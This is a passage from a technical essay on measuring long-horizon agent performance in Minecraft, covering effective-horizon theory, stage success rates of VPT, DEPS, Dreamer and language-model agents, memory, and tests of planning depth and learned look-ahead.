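Getting the log takes 60 attack commands in a row, and an agent that stops early gets nothing. If the agent attacks with probability 1/2 on each tick, a single try has a 1 in 2^60 chance of success, the figure Baker and colleagues give. An agent that keeps trying needs 2^(n+1) − 2 choices on average to attack n times in a row. For n = 60, at 20 choices a second, that takes 3.7 billion years. By comparison, the reinforcement learning in the VPT project covered about 22 years of game time. The real odds are even lower, since random mouse movements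 would soon turn the agent away from the tree.

If the software holds each choice for eight frames, with the same tree, reward and three seconds of chopping, eight attacks in a row are enough. The chance of that is 1 in 2^8, or 1 in 256, and the average wait is under four minutes.

The starting policy matters just as much. The definition of H allows GORP to finish its episodes with any policy, so a policy trained on recordings of people chopping trees can replace random play. If this policy attacks with a probability of 95% on each tick, it gets the log about once in 22 tries, since 0.95^60 ≈ 0.046. At 99%, it succeeds more than half the time.

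Treating the log as a task of its own, with two actions and a reward only at the end, gives these rough values:

| How the agent starts out | Chance of a log in one try | H |
|---|---|---|
| At random, choosing on every tick | 1 in 2^60 | 60 |
| At random, choosing on every eighth tick | 1 in 256 | 8 |
| Attacking 95% of the time, on every tick | 1 in 22 | 6 or 7 |
| Attacking 99% of the time, on every tick | 1 in 2 | 3 |

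The 95% and 99% figures are invented, but experiments with VPT show the same effect at full scale. Baker and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from three starting policies, with the same interface and rewards. The agent that started from a random policy never learned to collect logs reliably, though it occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves. The agent that started from a policy trained to imitate internet videos learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but it never learned to smelt an ingot. Only the third agent, whose starting policy had also been trained to imitate the opening minutes of play, learned the whole path to the diamond pickaxe.

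Smelting an ingot poses the same problem as getting a log, but later in the task. According to the team, the imitating policy was so unlikely to smelt an ingot, even when it had the materials, that there was hardly ever a success to reinforce. An agent can start with a high enough chance of success to learn nine milestones and still get stuck at the tenth.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested pretrained policies in 82 of their 155 tasks and found that H accurately predicted how starting from these policies changed how much training PPO needed. Most of the other formulas couldn't predict any change because they don't include the starting policy.

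### Chance and unfamiliar landscapes

GORP outputs a fixed list of actions, which is useless in a world the agent has never seen. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the effective horizon to *stochastic* environments, where the starting situation and the results of actions depend partly on chance.

SQIRL keeps GORP's random exploration but uses the results differently. GORP can return to exactly the same situation and average over many episodes from there. In a stochastic environment, the agent may never see the same situation twice, so SQIRL trains a neural network to estimate how much reward follows each action in each situation under random play. The network lets the agent apply what it learns from one Minecraft tree to another. SQIRL then applies up to a few rounds of Q-value iteration to these estimates,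 again with a network.

The definition changes as well. The first version of H depends on how many episodes GORP needs. The new version depends only on the task:

H = min over k of [k + log_A(1/Δ_k²)].

Total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Δ_k is the smallest difference, across all situations, between the Q^k values of the best and next-best actions. With 3 actions, k = 1 and a smallest difference of 1/27, H is 1 + log_3(729) = 7. If the difference were a third as large, H would be 9, because the learner needs more experience when a good action is harder to tell from a slightly worse one.

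The team made the 155 BRIDGE tasks stochastic by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action repeats. GORP solved only 26 of them, while SQIRL solved 69, deep Q-learning 76 and PPO 96. SQIRL never succeeded in a task where deep Q-learning and PPO both failed, and it matched them in 85% of the tasks where both succeeded. In more than half of the tasks, an agent could still get within 5% of the best possible result by picking the action with the highest value under random play.

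This brings the theory closer to Minecraft, where every episode has a different landscape. It also adds a second source of difficulty, because the amount of experience a learner needs now depends on how well its network generalises from the situations it has seen, as well as on H. But occasionally repeating an action adds much less randomness than generating a new world. The team still needed complete records of each task to calculate the best possible result, and no one has such records for the diamond task.

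### Why H is not a depth of planning

An H of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that a task requires thinking ten steps ahead, even though the definition mentions search. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an H of at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about getting a chicken across a busy road. But the task is 1-QVI-solvable, so it takes no search beyond the next action. That action accounts for 1 of the 10.2, and the other 9.2 is the base-3 logarithm of the number of random episodes for each action, which is up to 3^9.2, or about 25,000.

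H also describes the learner at the start of training, which may have little in common with the trained agent. In the log example, H falls from 60 to 8 when the software holds each command for longer, but an agent that has learned the task stands in front of a tree and keeps attacking in both cases. Similarly, a combination lock with 60 dials would have a very high H, but somebody who knows the combination can open it without looking ahead.

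We can infer equally little about the agent's plans from a low H. In the delayed task, H is close to 1, but an agent can still learn to act for a reward at the end of the episode, and it could do this through habit or foresight.

A high H means that learning by random exploration would take a huge amount of experience. If an agent has learned such a task anyway, something else must have helped. It may have had demonstrations, extra rewards or an exploration method that seeks out new situations, and it makes sense to ask which. Human play helped VPT, and an easier interface helped DreamerV3. Without values of H, we can't tell which of them had the harder learning problem, and the figure of 24,000 actions isn't enough to decide it.

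### Cotra's effective horizon length

Cotra (2020) used almost the same name, *effective horizon length*, for another measure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that transforms the economy. Her measure is the average amount of experience a model needs before one can tell with some confidence whether a small change to it made it better or worse. She measures it in subjective seconds, or seconds of experience at human speed. It gets longer if rewards are rare or noisy, actions take a long time to have their effect, or results depend heavily on luck.

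AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the definition in full and calls Cotra's report the earliest discussion of horizons the group knows of, though the group uses the term somewhat differently. METR's time horizon differs from both because it measures an amount of serial human labour (METR, 2026).

In Cotra's formula, the effective horizon length is a multiplier:

training computation = (computation per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per effective horizon) × (number of effective horizons).

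The last factor grows with the size of the model. Cotra's horizon length is also a factor, so doubling it doubles the compute needed for training. In the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues, H is an exponent, so adding 1 to it multiplies the number of samples needed by A.

Cotra's measure, the effective horizon length, can be far longer than the task. DreamerV3 found diamonds in 0.4% of its episodes at the end of training. If a change to the agent doubled that rate to 0.8%, a standard statistical test would need nearly 6,000 episodes of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If diamonds were the only feedback, the effective horizon length would therefore be thousands of hours for a 20-minute task. With feedback on logs as well, a change that affects log-chopping would show up much sooner.

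This factor was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She considered every value from one subjective second to several years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. Depending on the value, her median estimate for the training computation ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations. Her forecast was too slow, but that is only weak evidence about the horizon length. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, attributes most of the error to her estimate that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. According to the review, her forecast barely changes if one keeps only a horizon of hours to days.

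The main criticism of the formula is that nobody knows which horizon length to put into it. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch, gives two reasons. Measuring the length for a real task takes careful, expensive experiments, and even strong teams have got related measurements wrong. Guessing it from the nature of the task probably gives too high a figure, because people rarely train a model directly on a long task. They let it learn most of what it needs from quicker tasks, or start it on easier versions. For example, running a company has feedback loops of months or years, but somebody learning to run one gets most of the useful feedback much sooner. The researcher calls this conclusion weak and thinks the formula may still hold for direct training.

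Cotra partly anticipated this with her example of a model that answers customer service calls. She expects its effective horizon length to be much shorter than a call because a large share of the training goes into producing sensible English, where almost every word gives feedback.

Even with direct training, the number of attempts needed to learn a task may not be proportional to its horizon. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) tested this on a toy problem, recognising handwritten digits, by varying the discount factor to change the horizon. The number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy closely matched a fixed number plus a number proportional to the horizon, though the fit was worse at short horizons. Doubling the horizon therefore less than doubles the attempts needed, because some of them go towards learning to recognise digits, whatever the horizon. The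 toy problem leaves out rare rewards, which could increase the number of attempts a real task needs.

VPT shows why it is hard to choose a single horizon for the diamond task. While the policy was imitating videos, it got feedback on every action, so the horizon was a twentieth of a second. During reinforcement learning, the feedback came from obtaining items, seconds or minutes apart. An estimate based on the 20 minutes it takes to get a diamond pickaxe would not reflect that imitation made the reinforcement learning possible.

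## Finding the stage at which long attempts fail

VPT finds a diamond in almost 20% of its episodes. That figure would be the same whether the other episodes all failed at the first tree or all failed while the agent was searching for diamonds with an iron pickaxe. Those failures would reflect very different abilities, so it helps to check how far the failed attempts got.

### From milestone rates to stage rates

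The *stage success rate* is the share of episodes reaching one milestone that also reach the next. Working it out takes three steps:

1. Note how long the episodes last, what ends them and how the world is set up.
2. List the share of all episodes that reach each milestone, in order.
3. Divide each share by the one before it.

Baker and colleagues give figures for the last three items, both for VPT and for the people they paid to attempt the same task:

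| Item | VPT, all episodes | VPT, stage rate | People, all episodes | People, stage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | – | 57% | – |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | About 25% | 15% | 26% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | About 13% | 12% | 80% |

The team describes VPT as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. The stage rates show that its lead over people on diamonds comes from the earlier stages. Once they have an iron pickaxe, VPT and people are about equally likely to find a diamond. After finding one, people usually make the diamond pickaxe, but VPT usually doesn't.

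The division only works if every episode with the later item also has the earlier one. This is nearly always true on the diamond path, but an agent that gets sticks by breaking leaves, for example, needs no logs or planks, so its stage rate for sticks could exceed 100%.

A stage rate also isn't a pure measure of skill at that stage, because the agent arrives with whatever time and materials the earlier stages have left it. DEPS shows how much this can matter. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, its controller mined a diamond 35% of the time when it started with an iron pickaxe, against 0.59% for the full task with the same limit of 12,000 steps. DEPS made an iron pickaxe in 10% of separate attempts that lasted only 6,000 steps, so its stage rate for the diamond was probably no higher than 6%. The search was therefore about six times as likely to succeed when the agent began it with a full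 clock. (The 10% comes from about 30 attempts, so this is a rough comparison.)

### The missing diamond pickaxes

VPT turns about one in eight of its successful diamond searches into a pickaxe, while people manage four in five. There are several possible reasons:

- **More diamonds.** The pickaxe takes three, and the milestone only needs one.
- **Time.** An agent that finds its first diamond in the ninth minute of a ten-minute episode has little time left for the other two.
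- **Wood.** The pickaxe also takes two sticks and a crafting table, and VPT rarely collected spare logs.
- **Death.** An agent that dies drops everything and starts again near its original position. The episode continues and its first diamond still counts, but it has to recover its items or replace them.
- **Practice.** Even late in training, only about one episode in five got this far, so the agent had fewer chances to learn the last stage.

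Lack of incentive is a less likely explanation. Each diamond earned 8/3 points and each diamond pickaxe earned 8, with no limit on either, so an agent with three diamonds had good reason to craft the pickaxe.

The published totals don't show how much each cause contributes, but a tester could find out by starting the agent later in the task. If an agent given three diamonds, two sticks, a crafting table and ten minutes still doesn't make the pickaxe, the problem is crafting. If it succeeds with these supplies but fails when it has to find the wood, the problem is preparation.

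It also isn't clear how long the people had. They were supposed to make the pickaxe within 20 minutes, and the text of the paper gives 57%, 15% and 12% as shares of episodes, but a figure caption describes them as the shares of people who got each item within 10 minutes. People had as long as VPT if the limit was 10 minutes, but twice as long if it was 20, which would make VPT's diamonds more impressive and may explain some of the gap at the last stage. In a second-hand account that can add to the confusion, Wang and colleagues write that VPT reached its 20% within 20 minutes of play, although its reinforcement learning episodes lasted only 10 minutes.

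### Where VPT falls below 50%

VPT's success rate falls from 80% at the iron pickaxe to 20% at the diamond, with no milestone between them to show where it passes 50%, the level that METR uses for its time horizon. Since 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%, METR's curve would put the crossing halfway between the two items on a logarithmic time scale. If people took 8 minutes to get an iron pickaxe and 18 to get a diamond (invented figures), the crossing would be at √(8 × 18) = 12 minutes.

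This would be a weak measure of the horizon because it would rest on two points from a single task, separated only by a search for diamonds. It would also depend heavily on the ten-minute limit, since a longer episode would give VPT more time to dig.

### Diamond rates for other agents

The next table compares the last search across agents. The first three rows use milestones from a single task. The last four use averages that Li and colleagues report for groups of tasks that need iron or diamonds, so the ratios in those rows only approximate a stage rate. Optimus-1 is their own agent, and Jarvis-1 is an earlier agent that also uses a language model.

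| Agent | Iron pickaxe, or iron tasks | Diamond, or diamond tasks | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Over 80% | Almost 20% | About 25% |
| People in the VPT study | 57% | 15% | 26% |
| Dreamer 4 | 29% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Optimus-1 | 47% | 12% | 25% |
| Jarvis-1 | 36% | 9% | 25% |
| DEPS | 16% | 0.6% | 4% |
| People in the Optimus-1 study | 86% | 17% | 20% |

Five of the seven ratios, including both of those for people, lie between 20% and 26%. Even when a person is playing, about three quarters of the attempts that reach iron fail to reach diamonds, so the rarity of diamonds and the time limit probably cause much of the loss. Wang and colleagues put the frequency of diamonds at 0.0846%, or about one block in 1,200. A team that made diamonds more common in its test worlds would raise the rate without improving the agent, so the world's settings belong in the first step of the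 procedure.

Dreamer 4 and DEPS do much worse than this, so rarity can't be their only problem. Dreamer 4 had 60 minutes per episode, six times as long as VPT. It reached the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, but about two thirds of those failed before the iron pickaxe, and nearly all the rest failed before the diamond.

DreamerV3's results are harder to place because the headline figure counts something else. Hafner and colleagues plot the share of trained agents that ever discover each item, and for the diamond this is 100%. That sounds far better than a diamond in 0.4% of episodes, but the low rate nearly guarantees the high one. Each agent trains for 100 million steps and an episode lasts at most 36,000, so it plays at least 2,777 episodes. Even if only one episode in 1,000 yielded a diamond, the chance of at least one would be

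1 − 0.999^2777 ≈ 94%.

The share of agents that discover an item is a poor measure of how reliable the trained agent is, but it is still useful for comparing learning algorithms. None of the other algorithms in the comparison got past the iron pickaxe.

Su and colleagues report the newest results, from language models, as the mean number of milestones out of 10 over three runs, which is enough to recover the number of successes. With the searchable store of past observations, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 9.7 milestones. Three runs of at most 10 milestones can average 9.7 only if they reached 10, 10 and 9, so this agent found a diamond in two of its three runs. By the same reasoning, and using the reported spread, Claude Opus 5 found one in a single run and GPT-6 Astra in all three. Without the store, none of the three models completed more than 7 milestones in any run. An iron ingot requires seven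 earlier items on the list, so these runs stopped before the ingot and never reached the search for a diamond with the tool needed to mine one.

Three successes in three runs are impressive, especially with the same 12,000-step limit as VPT, but an agent with a true success rate of only 37% would succeed in all three about one time in 20. The conditions also differ from VPT's. These agents receive structured information such as their coordinates, while VPT receives only the screen image. A run can also include several lives in the same landscape, so an agent that dies can look up where it found iron last time.

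### A constant risk or a few hard stages

A simple explanation for the failure of long attempts is that every step carries the same small risk. If an agent gets each step right with probability r and can't correct any mistake, it completes n steps with probability r^n. A reliability of 99.99% per step sounds excellent, but over 24,000 steps it gives

0.9999^24,000 ≈ 9%.

If we instead divide the task into 12 stages and give the agent a 95% chance at each, the result is

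0.95^12 ≈ 54%.

The second agent makes a mistake in one of every 20 stages but still succeeds six times as often as the first. We therefore can't predict an agent's success rate from its reliability per unit unless we also know how many units the task has and whether a mistake in one ruins the attempt.

Most mistakes in Minecraft don't end the attempt, because the agent can correct them a moment later. Suppose the first agent recovers from nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its chance of making a mistake it can't recover from falls to 1 in 100,000 per step, and its success rate rises from 9% to 79%. The ability to recover can therefore matter more than the ability to avoid mistakes, and counting actions doesn't measure either ability.

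Toby Ord (2025) applied the idea of a constant risk to METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. He measured tasks in human time instead of steps and proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a person would need. Success then falls exponentially:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the human-time length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. (This is a different half-life from the one for discounted rewards.) The formula implies that an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of only 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than one minute. Ord found that this simple model could explain how success fell with length on METR's research and engineering tasks.

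A constant risk of failure fits VPT badly. If the diamond pickaxe takes people 20 minutes and VPT makes it in 2.5% of episodes, the half-life is about 3.8 minutes. VPT should then make stone tools, which take people 2.3 minutes, in about 65% of episodes, and an iron pickaxe in fewer. It actually makes an iron pickaxe in over 80%. The true median time for the diamond pickaxe is above 20 minutes, but even a median of 30 would only raise the prediction for stone tools to 75%. Early in the task, VPT fails less often than a constant risk implies, and towards the end it fails much more often.

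The separate tests of DEPS's controller also point to a few hard stages. Multiplying its success rates for all twelve milestones gives a predicted diamond rate of about 1%, not far from the actual 0.59%. Three of the twelve do most of the damage:

| What the controller has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chop one log | 39% |
| Mine three pieces of iron ore | 16% |
| Mine one diamond | 35% |
| The other nine milestones together | About 50% |

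The rates in the first three rows multiply to a predicted success rate of 2%. This estimate is rough because the agent can retry a failed subgoal, which raises the actual rate, and all the subgoals share one time limit, which lowers it. But it shows where improvement would help most. Perfect iron mining alone would multiply the predicted rate by six, while perfect crafting, smelting and cobblestone mining together would only double it.

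By the same reasoning, VPT's diamond rate would rise from 20% to 25% if it always made the iron pickaxe, and to 40% if the success rate of its final search doubled.

Letting that search run longer might improve it. Suppose VPT typically has five minutes left when it makes the iron pickaxe, and finds a diamond in 25% of those five-minute searches. If its chances were the same in each additional five minutes, ten extra minutes would raise the rate to 1 − 0.75^3 ≈ 58%. The five minutes are an assumption, and the calculation leaves out death and worn-out pickaxes. Still, running longer episodes would be a simple test. If they produce many more diamonds, the agent was running out of time, and if not, it was digging in the wrong place or had lost its tools.

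### Bad plans and bad execution

The stage at which an attempt fails doesn't show why it failed. An agent may arrive at the iron ore with a wooden pickaxe because it planned badly, or because it planned to make a stone pickaxe and failed to mine the stone. DEPS lets researchers distinguish these causes because its planner and controller are separate.

Wang and colleagues replaced the trained controller in DEPS with an oracle that carries out subgoals perfectly. DEPS obtained a diamond in 60% of attempts with the oracle, compared with 0.6% with the trained controller. Bad plans alone therefore account for about 40 failures in every 100 attempts, and the trained controller's execution accounts for nearly all of the other 60. The team concludes that the controller is the main bottleneck.

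Tests with a different planner support this. On 13 iron tasks, plans that GPT-4 wrote in one go succeeded about five times as often (3.1% against 0.6%) as those from Codex, the older model that DEPS normally used. In the full system, where the planner can revise its plans, GPT-4 still had to rely on the same controller and raised the success rate only from 12.6% to 16.4%.

But the two causes aren't fully independent, because a planner can sometimes make up for a weak controller. With the original planner and controller, success on the iron tasks was 0.6% when DEPS kept its first plan, 2.9% when it could revise the plan up to five times and 12.6% when it could keep revising. Some of these revisions corrected mistakes in the plan, and others may have dealt with a subgoal the controller failed to complete. A planner that never checks the inventory would fail in both cases.

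Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested execution without any planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each language model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The model didn't have to decide what to do next or know anything beyond the dictionary, so a wrong total was a failure of execution.

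Models that were almost perfect on the first turn still made mistakes as the task got longer, and larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones. This is partly because small error rates add up over many steps. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693. That difference would hardly show on a short test, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

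But the mistakes weren't independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the earlier conversation contained mistakes of their own. Planting errors in the history confirmed this effect. Larger models still showed it, but letting models reason in writing before each answer largely removed it. With this reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

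A language model can therefore fail a long task even when someone else has done all the planning, and it can also complete one without planning anything. In the running-total task, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong unless another mistake cancels it out, whereas a Minecraft player who miscounts the planks can open the inventory and count again.

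## Testing what the agent remembers and how far it looks ahead

A player who can open the inventory and count the planks doesn't have to remember how many there are. An agent can therefore finish a task far longer than its *memory span*, which is how far back its past observations can still affect its present action. The task can also be far longer than the agent's *planning depth*, the number of future decisions it takes into account when choosing the present one, so we can infer little about either from a finished task.

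### VPT's six seconds

VPT chooses each action from the latest 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. Its successful attempts at making a diamond pickaxe take 3 to 10 minutes, so this window covers 1% to 4% of the task. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) investigates how the agent keeps track of what it is doing.

The team first looked at *attention weights*, the numbers that set how much each past frame contributes to the current calculation. For each frame, they took the highest weight given by any of VPT's 64 attention heads. The last three or four frames always had high weights, and so did a few older key-frames. Some of these key-frames showed a block of dirt or cobblestone that had just broken, and another showed the message that appears when the player makes a stone pickaxe. The team suggests that the recent frames show what the agent is in the middle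 of doing and the key-frames show which stage it has reached, but calls this speculative.

Wiping the memory gives stronger evidence. When the team did this at every step, VPT barely reached a tree, chopped a single log and never crafted anything. It evidently needs its six seconds of memory, even where a single frame would show a person what to do next. The test is harsh, though, because VPT's memory is normally empty only at the start of an episode.

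In another test, the team replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red while the agent was looking at a tree. Once the picture returned, seeing the tree was enough to restart the chopping, and the probability of attacking went back to nearly 100% within a few frames. The agent's choice of where to turn the camera took much longer to recover.

Some information lasts beyond the window because the network's stored state can carry traces of older frames. The team inserted a picture of the inventory menu for one frame, and after that frame had left the window, the action probabilities still differed by about 0.1%. These results come from one trained version of one agent, and the team warns that another might work differently.

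### The inventory as a record of progress

An agent can get a long way with six seconds of memory because the inventory shows what it has already done. Consider a policy that goes down this list at every moment and follows the first rule that applies:

1. With an iron pickaxe, dig for diamonds.
2. With the materials for an iron pickaxe, craft one.
3. With iron ore, a furnace and fuel, smelt the ore.
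4. With a stone pickaxe, dig for iron ore.
5. With a wooden pickaxe, mine cobblestone and make the stone tools.
6. Otherwise, gather wood and make a wooden pickaxe.

The list leaves out details such as how many pieces of each material to collect. It starts with the latest item because crafting uses up materials, and an agent with an iron pickaxe shouldn't return to the trees just because it has run out of planks. None of the rules refers to the past, and the agent doesn't consider the diamond while chopping wood. The policy can still complete thousands of actions in the right order. Programmers could write these rules by hand, or a network could learn something equivalent.

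Hafner and colleagues give DreamerV3 an even better record of its progress by also showing it the highest count of each item so far in the episode. Only the first crafting table earns a reward, and a table disappears from the inventory once the player places it on the ground. Without the extra record, the agent would have to remember whether it had already made one.

VPT has to read its inventory from the screen, where one row of items is always visible and the rest appear only when the menu is open. Jucys and colleagues found that it copes well when items are hidden, so it probably uses recent frames as well as the current one. They also started it with enough logs for a crafting table. In most episodes, it used them for crafting and carried on with the task, so it can build on progress it didn't make. On the first try, however, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees.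 The team had to run more than 500 further episodes before they saw it do this again.

The inventory doesn't show where the agent left its crafting table, which tunnels it has already dug or where it saw iron before it had the right pickaxe. A longer memory should be most useful for keeping track of these.

### Giving an agent a longer memory

Su and colleagues tested this with the searchable store that they built for language models. The store contains every past frame along with the agent's position, its action and the result. The model also writes its own notes, reusable scripts and current plan, and revises them from time to time. The team removed one part at a time and counted milestones again. The table gives the averages over three runs for GPT-6 Astra:

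| Version | Diamond task (of 10) | Ender Dragon task (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete store | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Without the stored frames | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| With a plain log instead of the index | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Without the periodic revision | 9.0 | 9.0 |

With each removal, the agent reached about one fewer milestone on the diamond task and six or seven fewer on the dragon task. Memory may matter more on the longer task, but the diamond list has only 10 milestones, so an agent that nearly completes it has little room to improve.

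A second experiment shows more clearly that the memory helps by recording where the ore is. The team had new agents find and mine iron, diamond or gold in a world that another agent had already explored. With no inherited memory, 1 of 12 attempts succeeded, compared with 11 of 12 when the new agents received the explorer's full memory. Other agents received a copy that ended at step 3,000 or 6,000. They nearly always succeeded if the copy included the ore's location, and otherwise did no better than agents with no inherited memory.

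So a long memory helps mainly by recording where things are, at least on these tasks. Inherited scripts also helped, cutting the steps needed to make an iron shield by 30% and to cook meat by 26%, although the agents completed both tasks without them. Neither result shows how much remembering a plan helps, because no version of the memory store lacked only the plan.

Memory span is also a poor way to rank agents. VPT, with a six-second memory, finds diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, while the three language models found none in nine runs without the store. VPT had practised this one task for years of game time, and its weights already contain much of what a newcomer would have to remember or work out.

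### A test of foresight

A test of planning depth needs a situation where the right action now depends on something the agent will need several items later. The decision to go underground is a good candidate because there are no trees there, so the agent has to gather the wood for later items before it descends. A proposal for such a test follows.

The agent starts on the surface, among trees, with a stone pickaxe, a furnace and a crafting table. Its next item is iron ore, which lies at the bottom of a nearby shaft. In one version, it also has all the fuel and sticks it will need. In the other, it has none. The tester removes coal from the world, since coal would do as fuel, and records whether the agent gathers wood before it goes down. Three idealised agents would behave like this:

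| Agent | Gathers wood when fully supplied | Gathers wood when short |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues only the next item | Never | Never |
| Chops trees at the start out of habit | Always | Always |
| Prepares for later items | Never | Always |

The measure is the difference between the two columns, so an agent that simply gathers a lot of wood gets no credit. This matters for VPT. Jucys and colleagues report that it consistently chops four logs at the start of an episode, which is enough wood for everything up to the diamond pickaxe, with planks left over to burn as fuel. An agent that gathered wood only for the next item would stop at one log. But chopping four logs could be a habit VPT picked up in training, which can be tested by changing how many logs it needs.

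The tester can also vary how far ahead the missing item is needed. If only fuel is missing, the shortage shows up at the second item, the iron ingot. If the sticks for the iron pickaxe are missing, it shows up at the third item, and if only the sticks for the diamond pickaxe are missing, it shows up at the fifth. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* uses a similar design with people, who had to collect gems in problems that required a planning depth from 1 to 8. The researchers compared each person's first attempt with computer planners of every depth. At all eight levels, the planner with just enough depth for the problem matched people best. People adjusted how far they looked ahead, so a tester who used only one depth could badly misjudge them, and the same may be true of an agent.

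An agent could still pass by habit, since it may have learned the rule "if you have no sticks, chop a tree". To rule this out, the tester could change the recipe so that an iron pickaxe also requires a flower. The agent would learn the new recipe in a world where flowers grow everywhere, even in caves, and then face a world where they grow only on the surface. It would never have needed to carry a flower underground before, so it couldn't have learned to do so by habit.

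The test would take many episodes because agents choose their actions partly at random. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It went for the tree the first time and the diamond the second. With 100 episodes of each version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07,

so a gap of 20 percentage points would be convincing and a gap of 5 would not. At roughly 15 minutes of processor time per VPT episode, the 200 episodes would take about 50 hours.

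### How far people look ahead in a board game

Researchers have measured look-ahead more directly in board games, where they can list all the possible moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. They wrote a program that scores a position by its patterns, such as three in a row, then searches the most promising continuations, overlooking some patterns at random as people do. They adjusted the program's settings for each player to best predict that player's moves. It predicted 41% of new moves exactly.

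The planning depth is the length of the best line of play that the fitted program finds, counting each player's moves separately. It was between 4 and 6 moves. Over five practice sessions, the planning depth of 30 players rose by about one move. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. The team attributes 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less.

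The rise in planning depth with practice is more trustworthy than the depth estimates. Players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest lower depths, and the team says its estimates are higher because the program often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When the team added a rule that stopped the search earlier, the estimates fell, but the effect of practice remained. People who are new to a game may hardly search at all. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a model that looks one move ahead fitted newcomers' behaviour slightly better than one that looks three moves ahead.

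Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play the same four-in-a-row game. They used GPT-5 to extract every future move a model mentioned in its written reasoning. The deepest line averaged 1.0 to 3.5 moves, depending on the model. The figure for people is higher, but it comes from a fitted program and the models' figure comes from written reasoning, so the two aren't directly comparable.

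More surprisingly, the models' choices hardly depended on the deeper moves that they did write about. A formula that ignored everything after the first move predicted their decisions better than one that used the whole search, and this held for every model. The team then deleted parts of the reasoning in three of the models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. When the team put back only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the figure dropped below 5%, and restoring the deeper lines lowered it by at most another 2 percentage points. A Minecraft agent's written plan could likewise mention the diamond without the diamond having any influence on what it does next. (The study covers only models whose full reasoning is accessible, which excludes the leading commercial ones.)

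### Look-ahead inside a network

DreamerV3 doesn't search through future moves while it plays, but its policy network could still do something similar internally. Two studies have found networks that do this in other games.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search. The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. The researchers changed the position slightly, recorded the network's internal activity on the changed position, and copied the activity for one square into the network's calculation for the original position.

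The square where the player's second move would land mattered far more than expected. If the correct first move had a probability of 50%, for example, interfering with the network's activity at that square in the tenth layer would typically cut it to 13%. Interfering with the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle would, on average, cut it only to 37%. A simple *probe*, a small model trained to read information out of a network's activity, identified the landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

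The team picked these hard puzzles because they seemed to require look-ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, but the depth depended heavily on the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), learned preferences can also override look-ahead in this network, so a network may work out a future move and still not act on it.

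The second study is closer to Minecraft. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable by pushing one into a corner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts.

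Their probes could predict from the agent's activity which squares it would later step on and where it would push each box. These plans became more accurate when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, so it was using the extra time to improve them. The team then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activity to represent a plan to take the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of similar size. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

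### Adapting these methods to Minecraft

Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment. Answering it for Minecraft would require several changes to the method.

The chess and Sokoban networks keep separate activity for each square of the board, so researchers know where to look for a future move. VPT's input is a first-person image that shifts whenever the agent turns, so a probe for Minecraft would have to look for future items or decisions, such as whether the agent will chop another log before it goes underground. As in Sokoban, the agent's later behaviour would provide the probe's training labels.

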